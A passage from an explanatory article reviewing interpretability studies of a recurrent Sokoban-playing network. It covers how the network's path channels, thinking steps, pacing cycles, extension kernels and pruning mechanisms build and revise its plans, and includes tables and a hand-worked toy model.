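Editing the box and agent channels together raised the score to 88.1%. The network also has two groups of channels that represent only the agent's next action, and edits to these succeeded 98.9% and 99.7% of the time. These channels come just before the policy output, so editing them is close to changing the chosen move itself and reveals little about the longer plan.

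Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower probe scores to how probes are trained. A probe is trained to predict correctly, so it gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that correlate with the plan but don't influence the agent. Suppose that in the example with $p = (3, 4)$, only the first activation belonged to a path channel and the second merely tended to rise with it. The edit would change the first activation by 2.4 and the second by 3.2, but the change to the second would have no effect on the agent. The probe would still give the desired score of 30, although the network's plan had changed less than that score implied.

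This probably accounts for some of the gain, but the comparison is imperfect because the paper's default test set is medium levels, whereas the probe scores come from hard ones. For box movement, the gain is small compared with the uncertainty of about two points in each score. The gain for agent movement is much larger, though edits still fail almost half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these failures to box pushes, which they did not exclude. The agent channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box.

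### The route changes, but the targets do not

All of these edits change how the agent gets boxes onto targets. In the Shortcut experiments, an edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level, so every successful edit ended with all the boxes on the original targets. The tests on hard levels measured single moves and gave the agent no new destination.

An edit at the start of a level shows the same thing. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its hidden state, both leading from one box to the same target. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then kept the longer one. The edit had changed which route the network kept, but not where the target was.

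Retargeting would mean changing the destination and leaving the network to find a route there by itself. In these experiments, the researchers supplied part of a route, and the network completed it toward a target it already had. These direction edits change only the route, so they are not evidence of retargeting. Even if someone drew arrows leading a box to an empty square and the agent followed them, this would show only that the agent acts on its plan, not that the planner can accept a new destination, because the person drawing the arrows would have done the planning. Edits made with a probe for the agent's next target come closer to changing the destination.

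## Why does extra thinking time help the agent solve more levels?

The network revises its plan as it runs, even when nobody edits it. If researchers make the network wait before its first move, the plan becomes longer and more accurate, and the agent solves more levels. Without the wait, the agent sometimes pushes a box before it has worked out what to do with the others, which can make the level impossible to finish.

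### The size of the effect

Guez and colleagues discovered the effect in DRC networks trained on unfiltered levels. At the start of each level, they replaced up to ten of the agent's moves with *thinking steps*, in which the agent does nothing. The board stayed the same, so the network received no new information, only more passes through its recurrent layers. In a test of five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by about 5 percentage points. A standard LSTM without convolutions did not improve, so recurrence alone does not produce the effect.

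Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the experiment on all 50,000 medium validation levels in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an early version of FAR.AI's paper on its network. They showed the network the first board up to 16 extra times before letting it move. With six thinking steps, the solve rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), FAR.AI's plain-language account of the work, reports that the rate levelled off or fell slightly beyond six steps.

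The 4.7-point gain on medium levels sometimes appears with the wrong number of thinking steps. In a passage about the work of Guez's group, Taufeeque and colleagues' path-channel paper describes a 4.7% improvement from feeding the network the first observation ten times. That figure comes from FAR.AI's own network with six thinking steps. Guez's group tried at most ten steps, and FAR.AI puts that group's gain at 4.5 points.

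The average also hides some losses. The results for six thinking steps break down as follows:

| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of medium levels (%) |
|---|---|
| Solved, but unsolved without them | 6.87 |
| Unsolved, but solved without them | 2.23 |
| Solved either way, with a higher total reward | 18.98 |
| Solved either way, with the same total reward | 50.16 |
| Solved either way, with a lower total reward | 5.26 |
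| Unsolved either way | 16.50 |

With extra thinking time, the agent newly solves about three levels for every one it stops solving. If the extra time only changed outcomes at random, gains and losses would be much closer to equal. More time does hurt on a few levels. For example, the agent solves one level from an outside collection with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more.

### Early pushes that lock the level

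In one level that the agent solves only with extra time, it begins, without that time, by pushing a box one square to the right. It then goes back and pushes a second box onto its target, but by then a third box can no longer reach the target it needs. The agent puts the other boxes on targets and then mostly stands still. When it is given six thinking steps before moving, it starts with the second box and solves the level.

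To see whether this pattern was common, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when the agent got its first, second, third and fourth box onto a target. On average across all levels, thinking steps made each box arrive sooner. But in the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps and failed without them, the first three boxes arrived later and the fourth arrived a little sooner. Without thinking steps, the agent had evidently been filling the first targets too quickly.

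The result for the fourth box deserves less weight. Without thinking time, the agent never had all four boxes on targets at once in these levels, since that would have solved them. The averages leave out boxes that never reach a target, so the average without thinking time can include a fourth box only if the agent had already pushed another box off its target. The delay in placing the first three boxes doesn't have this problem, and it is the result that supports the explanation.

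Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that this impatience may be a reasonable response to the rewards. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so it may score higher by solving most levels quickly and failing a few than by always waiting. A rough calculation supports this. A six-move pause loses 0.6 points, and the trained network fails only 0.7% of unfiltered test levels. Rescuing a failed level could add at most about 26 points: 10 for finishing, 4 for the boxes and 12 for the steps saved. Even if the pause rescued every failed level, the average gain would be less than 0.2 points. Pausing on every level would therefore lower the total reward unless it also saved several moves later on, though pausing only on difficult levels could still raise it.

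### Longer solutions need more time

Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found this when they grouped the medium levels by the fewest thinking steps at which the agent solved them and compared the average lengths of the optimal solutions from their A\* solver.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tried a second measure of difficulty, the number of positions that A\* expanded before finding a solution. If the network explored positions in much the same order as A\*, it should have needed more time on levels where A\* expanded more positions. But the correlation was weak, and the results were noisy for small numbers of thinking steps. The number of positions A\* expands depends heavily on its heuristic, and they suspect that the network relies on different heuristics from their solver.

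The correlation may also be weak because the network updates every square of the board at once. Dead ends that A\* must examine one by one might then take the network little extra time, while a long route would still take many ticks because planned paths grow by only a few squares per tick. The weak correlation is therefore evidence that the network does not closely copy this particular A\* search, but we can infer little from it about whether the network searches in some other way.

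The smaller DRC(1,1), which has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move, also solves more levels with extra time. For this network, however, the levels that need more thinking steps do not have longer solutions. It may be unable to maintain a long plan, even with extra time. A probe for box directions predicts its near-term pushes well but is worse at predicting distant ones than the same kind of probe on DRC(3,3).

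### The plan grows during the wait

In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues kept their agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they used their probes to decode the agent's planned approaches and box pushes from layer 3, then compared these with what the agent later did. The macro F1 scores for both rose over the 15 ticks. The plans decoded from the other two layers also improved.

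FAR.AI's network behaves the same way. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured plan length by counting the squares with a predicted box push and by following unbroken chains of predicted pushes from each box. Both measures grew during the thinking steps, and the F1 score of the box probe rose to about 84%. For DRC(1,1), the score reached only about 60%. The plan improved between the three ticks within each step and from one step to the next.

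A rising F1 score is evidence that the plan is getting better only when combined with the solve rates. The score compares the plan with the moves the agent eventually makes, so it would also rise if the network were gradually settling on a bad solution. During the same kind of wait, the decoded plan comes closer to the agent's final behavior, and that behavior solves more levels.

For comparison, FAR.AI trained a ResNet, which has no memory between steps. Its decoded plan does not improve as the agent takes more steps, because the network has to compute the whole plan again from each new board. Repeating the same board would produce exactly the same output.

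### Does the agent pace to gain time?

FAR.AI's agent cannot choose to stand still, but it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same board position without touching a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this *pacing*. In one level, the agent walks back and forth across the board several times before its first push. When given six thinking steps first, it goes straight to the first box and then plays the same solution as before.

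Each wasted step reduces the agent's reward, so it is surprising that the agent still moves in cycles after two billion steps of training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues propose that this behavior persisted through training because it gives the network time to finish its plan. After merging overlapping cycles, they found 13,702 on medium levels, and they tested their explanation in several ways.

Most cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete and a wrong push can do the most damage. Six thinking steps before the first move eliminate about 75% of these early cycles, compared with about 60% for DRC(1,1).

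The researchers also held the agent still for $N$ thinking steps when it was about to walk a cycle of $N$ steps. In 82.39% of cases, no new cycle began in the next $N$ steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after walking the cycle. Thirty steps is long enough to finish a typical unfiltered level. So in most of these cases, walking the cycle only gave the agent more time to think.

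The decoded plans fit this account. On hard levels, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues paired each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode where the agent was not in a cycle:

| Box plan on hard levels | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start (%) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Gain in F1 per step (points) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth in plan length per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |

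The agent paces when its plan is unusually poor, and the plan improves faster than usual while it paces. The difference in starting quality is more informative than the faster improvement. A plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%, so some of the faster improvement would probably occur whatever the agent was doing. Plan length also grows more slowly outside cycles because the agent's pushes remove squares from the plan.

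None of this shows that training favored pacing *because* it gives the agent time to plan. An agent with an unfinished plan might wander because it has not settled on a direction. In that case, too, the plan would be poor when the wandering began, and thinking steps would remove the wandering by letting the agent settle. The two accounts differ over whether the agent would choose a way to wait with a smaller penalty if it had one.

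The FAR.AI group trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with an added option to stay put. The penalty for each move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for staying put was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. The smaller the penalty for staying put, the more often the agents did so, while the total number of steps they spent standing still or walking in cycles stayed about the same or fell slightly. We would expect this if the agents need a certain amount of time and get it in whichever way is penalized least. The count leaves out cycles after the agent has placed its last box, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable tends to walk in circles until time runs out.

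This experiment is the best evidence that most pacing serves a purpose, but reducing the penalty for staying put did not make the agents better players. It changed how they spent their time, and the share of medium levels they solved fell from 70% to 60% as the penalty shrank. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but the drop is twice as large as the gain from six thinking steps.

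Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call most cycles "deliberate", which suggests more than the evidence supports. They trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle, and its F1 score was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. They conclude that the network probably does not represent that it is pacing. Training could still have favored pacing by making pushes less likely whenever the plan is incomplete. Some cycles are probably accidental, since the plan often improves no faster during a cycle than at other times.

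### When the benefit appears in training

The benefit of thinking time appears early in training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested copies of their network saved during training, and compared the solve rate after eight thinking steps with the rate after none. The difference was already large after 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the full run. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

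Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network learned when it needed to pace, so free time at the start became less useful. Extra time may also have helped less because the network had far fewer failures left to correct. Without thinking steps, it solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and 76.6% by the end. On hard levels, many of which remained unsolved, the benefit did not shrink.

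Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when they made it wait five steps. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately benefited more from waiting, and the correlation was strong for all three layers.

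This correlation is less convincing because both quantities tend to rise with training, and almost any two skills that a network acquires over the same 50 million steps will be correlated across its saved copies. A more specific result is that the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as its decoded plan began to improve during the wait. The planning explanation predicts this timing, since an agent that had a readable plan but could not improve it would have no obvious reason to benefit from waiting.

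### Is the extra time only deeper feature extraction?

When FAR.AI released its network, one reader asked whether the extra thinking time had anything to do with planning. The network might instead be computing more complex features of the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. Thinking steps do make the network deeper in one sense, since six of them add 54 layers of computation to the nine that normally come before the first move.

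The behavior alone cannot rule this out. A network that had computed better features would also avoid harmful early pushes, and it might stop wandering once those features were ready. One of FAR.AI's own comparisons favors the objection. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that saved copies of DRC(3,3) and the ResNet that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on medium and hard ones. If recurrence provided a special ability to plan, one might expect DRC(3,3) to do better on the harder levels.

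The probes show some of what the extra layers compute, which can't be seen from behavior alone. During the wait, the network fills in a map of future box pushes, and the editing experiments showed that the agent acts on that map. At least part of the extra computation therefore goes into extending and correcting the plan.

An experiment on the network's memory supports the same conclusion. The board does not change during a thinking step, so the step can help only through the information the network carries forward. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues erased this information from selected channels during play and let the network recompute those channels from the previous board alone. Erasing it from the 59 path channels, which track future moves, cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the rate by only 10.5%, while erasing it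 from 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Most of the useful information that passes from one step to the next is therefore in the channels that hold the plan.

However, feature extraction may include planning. The ResNet also builds a plan that probes can read, in one pass from the board to the move. Probes on its separate layers show that the plan improves through the early and middle layers, where the F1 score reaches 63.9%. A deep network can evidently compute future pushes as features of the current board, and DRC(3,3) may do something similar by reusing its layers. The probe evidence therefore shows that the extra time improves the plan, but it leaves open whether the network does this through search.

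The evidence linking the improved plan to the extra solved levels is also indirect, because the memory experiment covered ordinary play rather than thinking steps. A more direct test would freeze the path channels during thinking steps while the rest of the network runs, then measure how much of the 4.7-point gain remains.

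## How does the network build and revise a plan?

Extra ticks help because the network uses them to extend its planned box routes, join them and erase the parts that lead nowhere. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that they could not fully explain how the network does this using probes and sparse autoencoders, the latter of which split activations into many rarely active features. For the later path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network's filters pass numbers from one channel to another.

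In outline, short pieces of path appear next to boxes and targets, and filters lengthen them from both ends until they meet. Negative values spread back from walls and erase failed pieces. Where two directions compete at one square, they suppress each other until only one is left.

### What the 96 channels hold

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 output channels by hand and grouped them by what activates them. The activation of a *path channel* at a square represents a future move from that square.

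| Group | Channels | What a high activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which a box will go in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will go in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, in some cases boxes or the agent |
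| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other three make up the remaining 37. These counts put each channel in one group. The paper's detailed list also counts the eight next-action channels under the agent's directions, so it has 18 channels for the agent instead of 10, and a total of 104 instead of 96.

Many channels are shifted a square or two relative to the board, and some mark a move with a strongly negative number. For simplicity, "high" here means that a channel marks a move, whether the number is positive or negative.

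To check their labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations. They first used only facts about the current board, such as where the boxes and empty targets are, and then added the future moves of the boxes and agent. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were:

| Correlation (%) | Board only | Board and future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 21 | 66 |
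| Agent movement, including next action | 13 | 51 |
| Combined path | 23 | 48 |
| Entity | 71 | 77 |
| Unlabelled | 16 | 40 |

The entity channels mostly represent the current board, while the box and agent channels depend heavily on what happens later. The unlabelled channels gain about as much from the future moves as the combined ones do, so some unlabelled channels probably carry parts of the plan too. The 59 path channels are therefore less clearly separate from the other 37 than the counts suggest.

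The memory-reset experiment still supports the division. Resetting the 59 path channels cuts the solve rate by 57.6% relative to the intact network, compared with 41.3% for 37 random path channels and 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. If the intact network solves its usual 76.6% of medium levels, the solve rates after these resets are about 32%, 45% and 69%.

### How one tick updates a channel

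At each tick, a ConvLSTM layer computes four board-shaped grids called gates, $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$. The first is

$$i = \tanh(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{\text{below}} + W_2 * h_{\text{old}} + b).$$

Here $e$ is the encoded board, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the output of the layer below, and $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own output from the previous tick. The symbol $*$ means sliding a small filter over the board, and $b$ is a constant. Gate $o$ has the same form with its own filters. Gates $j$ and $f$ replace $\tanh$, which gives values between −1 and 1, with a sigmoid, which gives values between 0 and 1. The layer then updates its memory $c$ and its output $h$:

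$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two grids square by square.

When $j$ is close to zero at a square, almost nothing new enters the memory there, whatever the value of $i$. When $o$ is negative, it reverses the sign of the output. In the original design by Guez and colleagues, $o$ is a sigmoid, so it can shrink the output but not reverse its sign.

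LSTMs are designed to keep long-term information in $c$, but this network relies on $c$ surprisingly little. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced $c$ with its average value at the first tick of every move, and the solve rate fell by 21%. Doing the same to $f$ lowered it by less than 3%. When they did it to $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$, the network could not solve any levels. Most of the plan therefore passes from tick to tick in the output $h$, through the recurrent filters.

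### One square, two pushes

The separate channels for near and distant moves matter when two boxes will cross the same square, one moving right soon and the other moving down much later. With a single set of four direction channels, the network could not represent which push comes first.

Seven of the 20 box channels and one of the 10 agent channels are *long-term*, used for distant moves. The others are *short-term*. Before the first push, the short-term right channel and the long-term down channel are both high at the shared square, while the short-term down channel is low. It becomes active after the first box has moved right.

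The gates control this transfer. The long-term down channel sends its signal to the short-term down channel throughout, but until the push to the right happens, the short-term right channel drives the down channel's $j$ gate towards zero at that square, which blocks the signal. Once the box has moved, the network receives the new board and erases the completed move from the plan, using filters that detect boxes and the agent. The right channel's activation then falls, the $j$ gate opens, and the signal for the later push enters the short-term down channel. Taufeeque and colleagues inferred these steps by averaging the contributions to each gate over many such squares, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

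### Path fragments and how they grow

The network computes the first path fragments directly from the image of the board. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so its two layers and a gate's own filter are equivalent to a single 9×9 filter, which covers four squares in every direction. For a typical box-right channel, this filter activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. The first fragments can therefore span several squares before the recurrent filters add anything.

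The recurrent filters between path channels then lengthen the fragments. Taufeeque and colleagues call them *plan extension kernels*, and they come in two kinds:

- A *linear* kernel continues a path in a straight line. If the box-right channel is high at one square, the forward kernel raises it at the next square to the right, where the box would arrive. The backward kernel raises it at the next square to the left, from which the box could have come.
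- A *turn* kernel connects channels for different directions. If a box will go right from a square, it raises the box-down channel at the square where the box would arrive.

The linear kernels have larger weights, so a path usually continues straight and turns only when it can't go further. Together, the kernels encode where each push leaves a box. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to the transition model of a planning program, the part that specifies which positions each move can lead to.

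A 3×3 filter can move information only one square at a time, but all three layers have path channels, so a path can grow by several squares per tick. On a 20×20 level, the paths extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target by the fourth tick.

Bush and colleagues had already seen similar growth when they decoded their separately trained network's plan tick by tick. In the levels they show, some routes grow forward from a box, others grow backward from a target, and several grow at the same time. These pictures could not show what made the routes grow, but the kernels in the FAR.AI network provide a mechanism. The AI research agents that Du and Chung tested did not rediscover planning from both ends.

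The clear pattern of forward and backward extension appeared when the researchers averaged the filters over many pairs of channels. When they plotted the individual filters that connect box-down channels to each other, many had this pattern, but most did not. The description of forward and backward extension is therefore accurate for the combined effect of many filters, but it may miss what some of them do.

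### How one direction wins

At a junction, several directions may be active for the same box, but the agent can push it only one way. The short-term box channels select one direction through a *winner-takes-all mechanism*. At each square, a channel for one direction strengthens itself and weakens those for the other directions, so a small initial lead grows until only the strongest direction remains. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so they can hold a plan for later while the short-term channels select the current move.

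Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target: down then right, or right then down. Both routes were visible by the second tick, with similar activations at the box. By the sixth tick, the network had settled on going down first. The down channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the right channels do, which breaks the tie.

The researchers then set the filters connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes stayed active, and the network could no longer select one. This is direct evidence that these filters select the route, but it comes from a single level built for the purpose.

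### How walls stop and prune a path

A linear kernel by itself would extend a path into a wall or past a target. Negative signals from the encoded board and the entity channels prevent this by cancelling the activation that spills into those squares.

Sometimes a path reaches a dead end, and the network has to remove squares it has already filled in. The kernels that extended the path also remove these squares. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a negative value at an obstacle passes back along the path and erases its last few steps, which lets another route emerge. They call this a form of backtracking.

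*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, follows the process on a 20×20 level with several dead ends. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue up the board or turn left. It went up because the linear kernels are stronger, turned when it met a wall, and then ran into a second wall. There, the $o$ gate of a long-term box-right channel was strongly negative, which made the channel's output negative. The negative value spread back to the junction and weakened the upward route, and the leftward path took over and connected with the path from the box. Snapshots show the blocked path during the sixth move and the corrected one during the tenth.

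To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the failed route and tried to connect the two paths straight through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases in which a planned square had lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive instead prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

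The result for long-term channels is strong evidence that negative values cause the pruning. In short-term channels, negative values do not account for about half of the losses. Taufeeque and colleagues note that negative values in these channels also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism and from rules of thumb that keep boxes from getting stuck, and say they did not filter out such cases. The test also covers only cases selected for having a negative neighbour, so it does not measure how many of the network's changes of plan happen this way.

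A simpler network trained at FAR.AI seems to work similarly. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent network trained to mark the path between two points in a 9×9 maze and then run on a 33×33 one. Judging from its output over 40 iterations, the network marks the two endpoints as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both values along the corridors. At a junction, the spread pauses until all but one of the branches have filled, and continues as negative only if all the filled branches are negative. This works because those mazes have no loops, so a dead end can never be part of the solution. This account is based only on looking at images of the output, with no interventions to test it. Filling dead ends would not be enough in Sokoban, because boards often have loops and open areas where the network has to choose between routes that could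 both work.

### A corridor worked by hand

The toy model below shows how extension, inhibition and pruning work together. Its weights are invented, and it replaces the network's gates with a rule that limits every value to between −1 and 1.

Take five squares in a row, A to E, with a box on A and the target just to the right of E. Let $r_x$ be the box-right activation at square $x$. At every tick, each square adds the board's input to 0.8 times the previous value of each neighbour:

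$$r_x \leftarrow b_x + 0.8\,r_{x-1} + 0.8\,r_{x+1}.$$

The board's input $b_x$ is 0.5 at A, where the box is, and at E, from which a push to the right reaches the target. It is zero elsewhere. Stopping signals keep the squares beyond both ends at zero.

| Tick | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
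| 4 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At tick 3, for example, C receives 0.8 × 0.40 from each side, for a total of 0.64. The two halves of the path have met, just in time for the first move. If the path grew only from the box, it would not reach E until tick 5.

Now change the level. Put a wall on C, so that B is a dead end with walls above and below it, and put the target directly below A. The player can get behind the box for either push. The correct move is to push it down, but the box-right channel has a slightly stronger start. Let $d$ be the box-down activation at A, with an input of 0.4 from the board, and let the two directions at A inhibit each other with a weight of 0.5:

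$$r_A \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.8\,r_B - 0.5\,d, \qquad d \leftarrow 0.4 - 0.5\,r_A, \qquad r_B \leftarrow 0.8\,r_A + 0.8\,r_C.$$

The wall square C stays at zero until the path reaches B. At the next tick, it changes to −1 and stays there.

| Tick | Right from A | Right from B | Wall at C | Down from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.24 | −1 | 0.25 |
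| 4 | 0.57 | −0.20 | −1 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.35 | −1 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.16 | −0.54 | −1 | 0.24 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −0.67 | −1 | 0.32 |
| 8 | −0.19 | −0.84 | −1 | 0.43 |
| 9 | −0.39 | −0.95 | −1 | 0.50 |

At tick 3, going right leads by 0.75 to 0.25. If the agent moved now, it would push the box into the dead end and lose the level. But the wall's negative value reaches B at tick 4 and A at tick 5. By tick 6, going down is ahead, and its lead then grows because the weakened right channel no longer suppresses it. A single thinking step adds three ticks, which is enough for the agent to make the correct first push instead of the one that loses the level.

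If the wall's value is +1 instead of −1, the box-right activations at A and B both rise to 1 by tick 5, and the plan runs into the wall. The real network made the same mistake when the researchers forced its wall activations to be positive.

### From the box's path to the agent's next move

The network copies a box's route to produce moves for the agent. Because the agent pushes a box down from the square above, the filters copy the activations of a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up. This helps explain why edits to the agent's planned steps have so little effect during a push, when the agent's path is largely a copy of the box's.

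The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the walk from the agent to the box. Negative signals stop these paths at the agent's square and at boxes. The agent's plan therefore combines copied box routes with the walking routes that connect them.

Four of the next-action channels, one for each direction, then pick out the next move from all these planned steps. They combine the planned agent moves with a signal that marks the agent's square. The planned direction at that square activates the matching channel and suppresses the other three. The result builds up over the ticks through the $f$ gate, which the researchers found to be important only here.

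The other four next-action channels take the highest value from the first four and spread it over the whole board. The dense layer then reads the chosen direction from them, wherever the agent is.

### The same mechanisms in other training runs

To check whether these mechanisms were specific to one network, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for them in their four other DRC(3,3) networks. They labelled channels automatically rather than by hand. A channel received a label if it distinguished squares where a particular future move occurred from squares where it did not, with an AUC above 0.95. AUC is the probability that the channel ranks a random square of the first kind above a random square of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

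In the new networks, this method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels, and every network had both short-term and long-term channels. These counts are approximate. In the original network, the same method found 31 box channels, compared with 20 in the manual list, and its box and agent labels agreed with the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%.

The average extension kernels have the expected forward and backward pattern in all the networks, and most, but not all, of the networks have the winner-takes-all pattern. The researchers did not repeat their interventions on the new networks, so we know that these networks have similar filters but not that the filters have the same effects. The networks also share an architecture whose filters move information from square to square, which suits this kind of planning. A network with a different architecture might learn something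 quite different.

The inhibition appears early in training. In copies saved during the original run, Taufeeque and colleagues measured $s$, the average weight with which a direction acts on itself, and $q$, the average weight with which it acts on the others. They combined the two into

$$\frac{s - q}{|s| + |q|}.$$

This score rose from −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the full run. The change looks sudden partly because the score equals +1 whenever $s$ is positive and $q$ is negative, however small they are. At 19 million steps the weights had the right signs but had not reached full strength, and they kept growing to about 0.5 for $s$ and −0.2 for $q$. Even so, the inhibition was in place well before 70 million steps, by which time the agent already benefited greatly from thinking time.

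### What the mechanisms do not explain

The mechanisms explain how a route forms for one box much better than how the network coordinates four. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network determines when to switch. They also found that it processes each box separately instead of representing the positions of all the boxes together. That makes it harder to explain how the agent solves levels in which one box has to be moved before another.

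Some route choices are also puzzling. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan even when the change does not affect the best solution. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The researchers have not identified why the paths grow this way.

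The 21 unlabelled channels may help the network build and revise its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful in their list of channels, but write in the main text that unlabelled channels are sometimes important and seem to play a larger role on difficult levels. They are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term path channels predict the next action with an AUC above 0.99. This evidence is weak, since a channel can predict the next move almost perfectly even if other channels also influence that move by another route. A direct test would be to cut the connections from the unlabelled channels to the short-term path channels and check whether the unlabelled channels still affect the agent's moves.

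## Where do the target squares enter the planning?

The planned paths end on targets, so information about the targets has to reach the path channels. If it all passed through one internal record, editing that record would change the plan to match, which is what the record test checks for. Taufeeque and colleagues found a more direct arrangement in the FAR.AI network, where a target's colour acts on the path channels through many separate filters. Other channels also mark the targets, but neither research group has shown that changing the target in those channels redirects the plan.

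### From a pink pixel to a planned push

The network receives three numbers for each square of the board, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Call this picture $x$. The encoder applies two sets of filters, $W_{E1}$ and $W_{E2}$, and adds constants:

$$e = W_{E2} * (W_{E1} * x + b_{E1}) + b_{E2}.$$

Every gate in every layer then applies its own filter to the encoded board $e$. For the output gate $o$, this filter is $W_{oe}$, and its result $W_{oe} * e$ is one of the terms that the gate adds up. There is no nonlinear step between the picture and that sum, so the three filters collapse into one:

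$$W_{oe} * e = A * x + b, \qquad A = W_{oe} W_{E2} W_{E1}.$$

Here $b$ collects all the constants, and the equation is exact except near the edges of the board. The combined filter $A$ is the 9×9 filter that starts the path fragments.

Taufeeque and colleagues split the combined filters by colour to see how each kind of object contributes. In the bottom layer, a target activates each box channel on the side from which a box would arrive: box-right to its left, box-left to its right, box-down above it and box-up below it. Each target therefore starts with short trails pointing toward it, which the extension kernels then lengthen.

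Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target adds 0.5 to the box-right gate one square to its left and 0.3 two squares to its left. A target in column 6 then adds 0.5 in column 5 and 0.3 in column 4. A second target in column 7 of the same row adds 0.5 in column 6 and 0.3 in column 5, which brings column 5 to 0.8. The contributions add up, and nothing at this stage selects one target over the other.

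The network also applies the same filter at every square, so a target has the same effect wherever it is, except at the edges. This explains much of the network's success on the picture test. The filters also have no fixed number of targets built in, which is relevant to levels with extra targets.

### Each path channel has its own filter

The filters differ between channels. L0H17 (output channel 17 of layer 0, the bottom layer, in the notation of Taufeeque and colleagues) is one of the six box-right channels. Its output-gate filter starts paths only at the squares of boxes and the agent, not around targets. The output-gate filters of L0H20 and L0H23, which represent distant box pushes down and left, detect whether a target or the agent is several squares away in a particular direction.

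The published dimensions imply 384 of these combined filters (3 layers × 32 channels × 4 gates). Taufeeque and colleagues print only those for the output gates of the bottom layer. Any claim about how far the others respond to targets is therefore an inference from the architecture, which gives every gate access to the encoded board, and from the informal descriptions of individual channels.

A filter on the output gate does not determine the channel's activation by itself, because the other gates have filters too. Measuring exactly how much a target contributes to a path would require tracing its effect through all four gates.

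All the target information passes through the encoded board $e$, which all 384 filters take as input. An experimenter could move a target by subtracting its contribution from $e$ and adding it at another square. Because the encoder is linear, the correct edit away from the edges is the encoded difference between two pictures, $W_{E2} * W_{E1} * (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$, which would have the same effect as drawing the target somewhere else. The edit would therefore repeat the picture test and reveal nothing about any record further inside the network.

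### Stopping a path at the target

A target also marks where a path should stop. Taufeeque and colleagues show this for L1H13, a box-right channel in the middle layer, which receives a completed path from L0H17 through the extension kernels. Because the kernels work in both directions, they extend the path at both ends, onto the squares of the box and the target. The encoded board and the bottom layer's target channels both contribute negative values at those squares, which cancel the unwanted extension.

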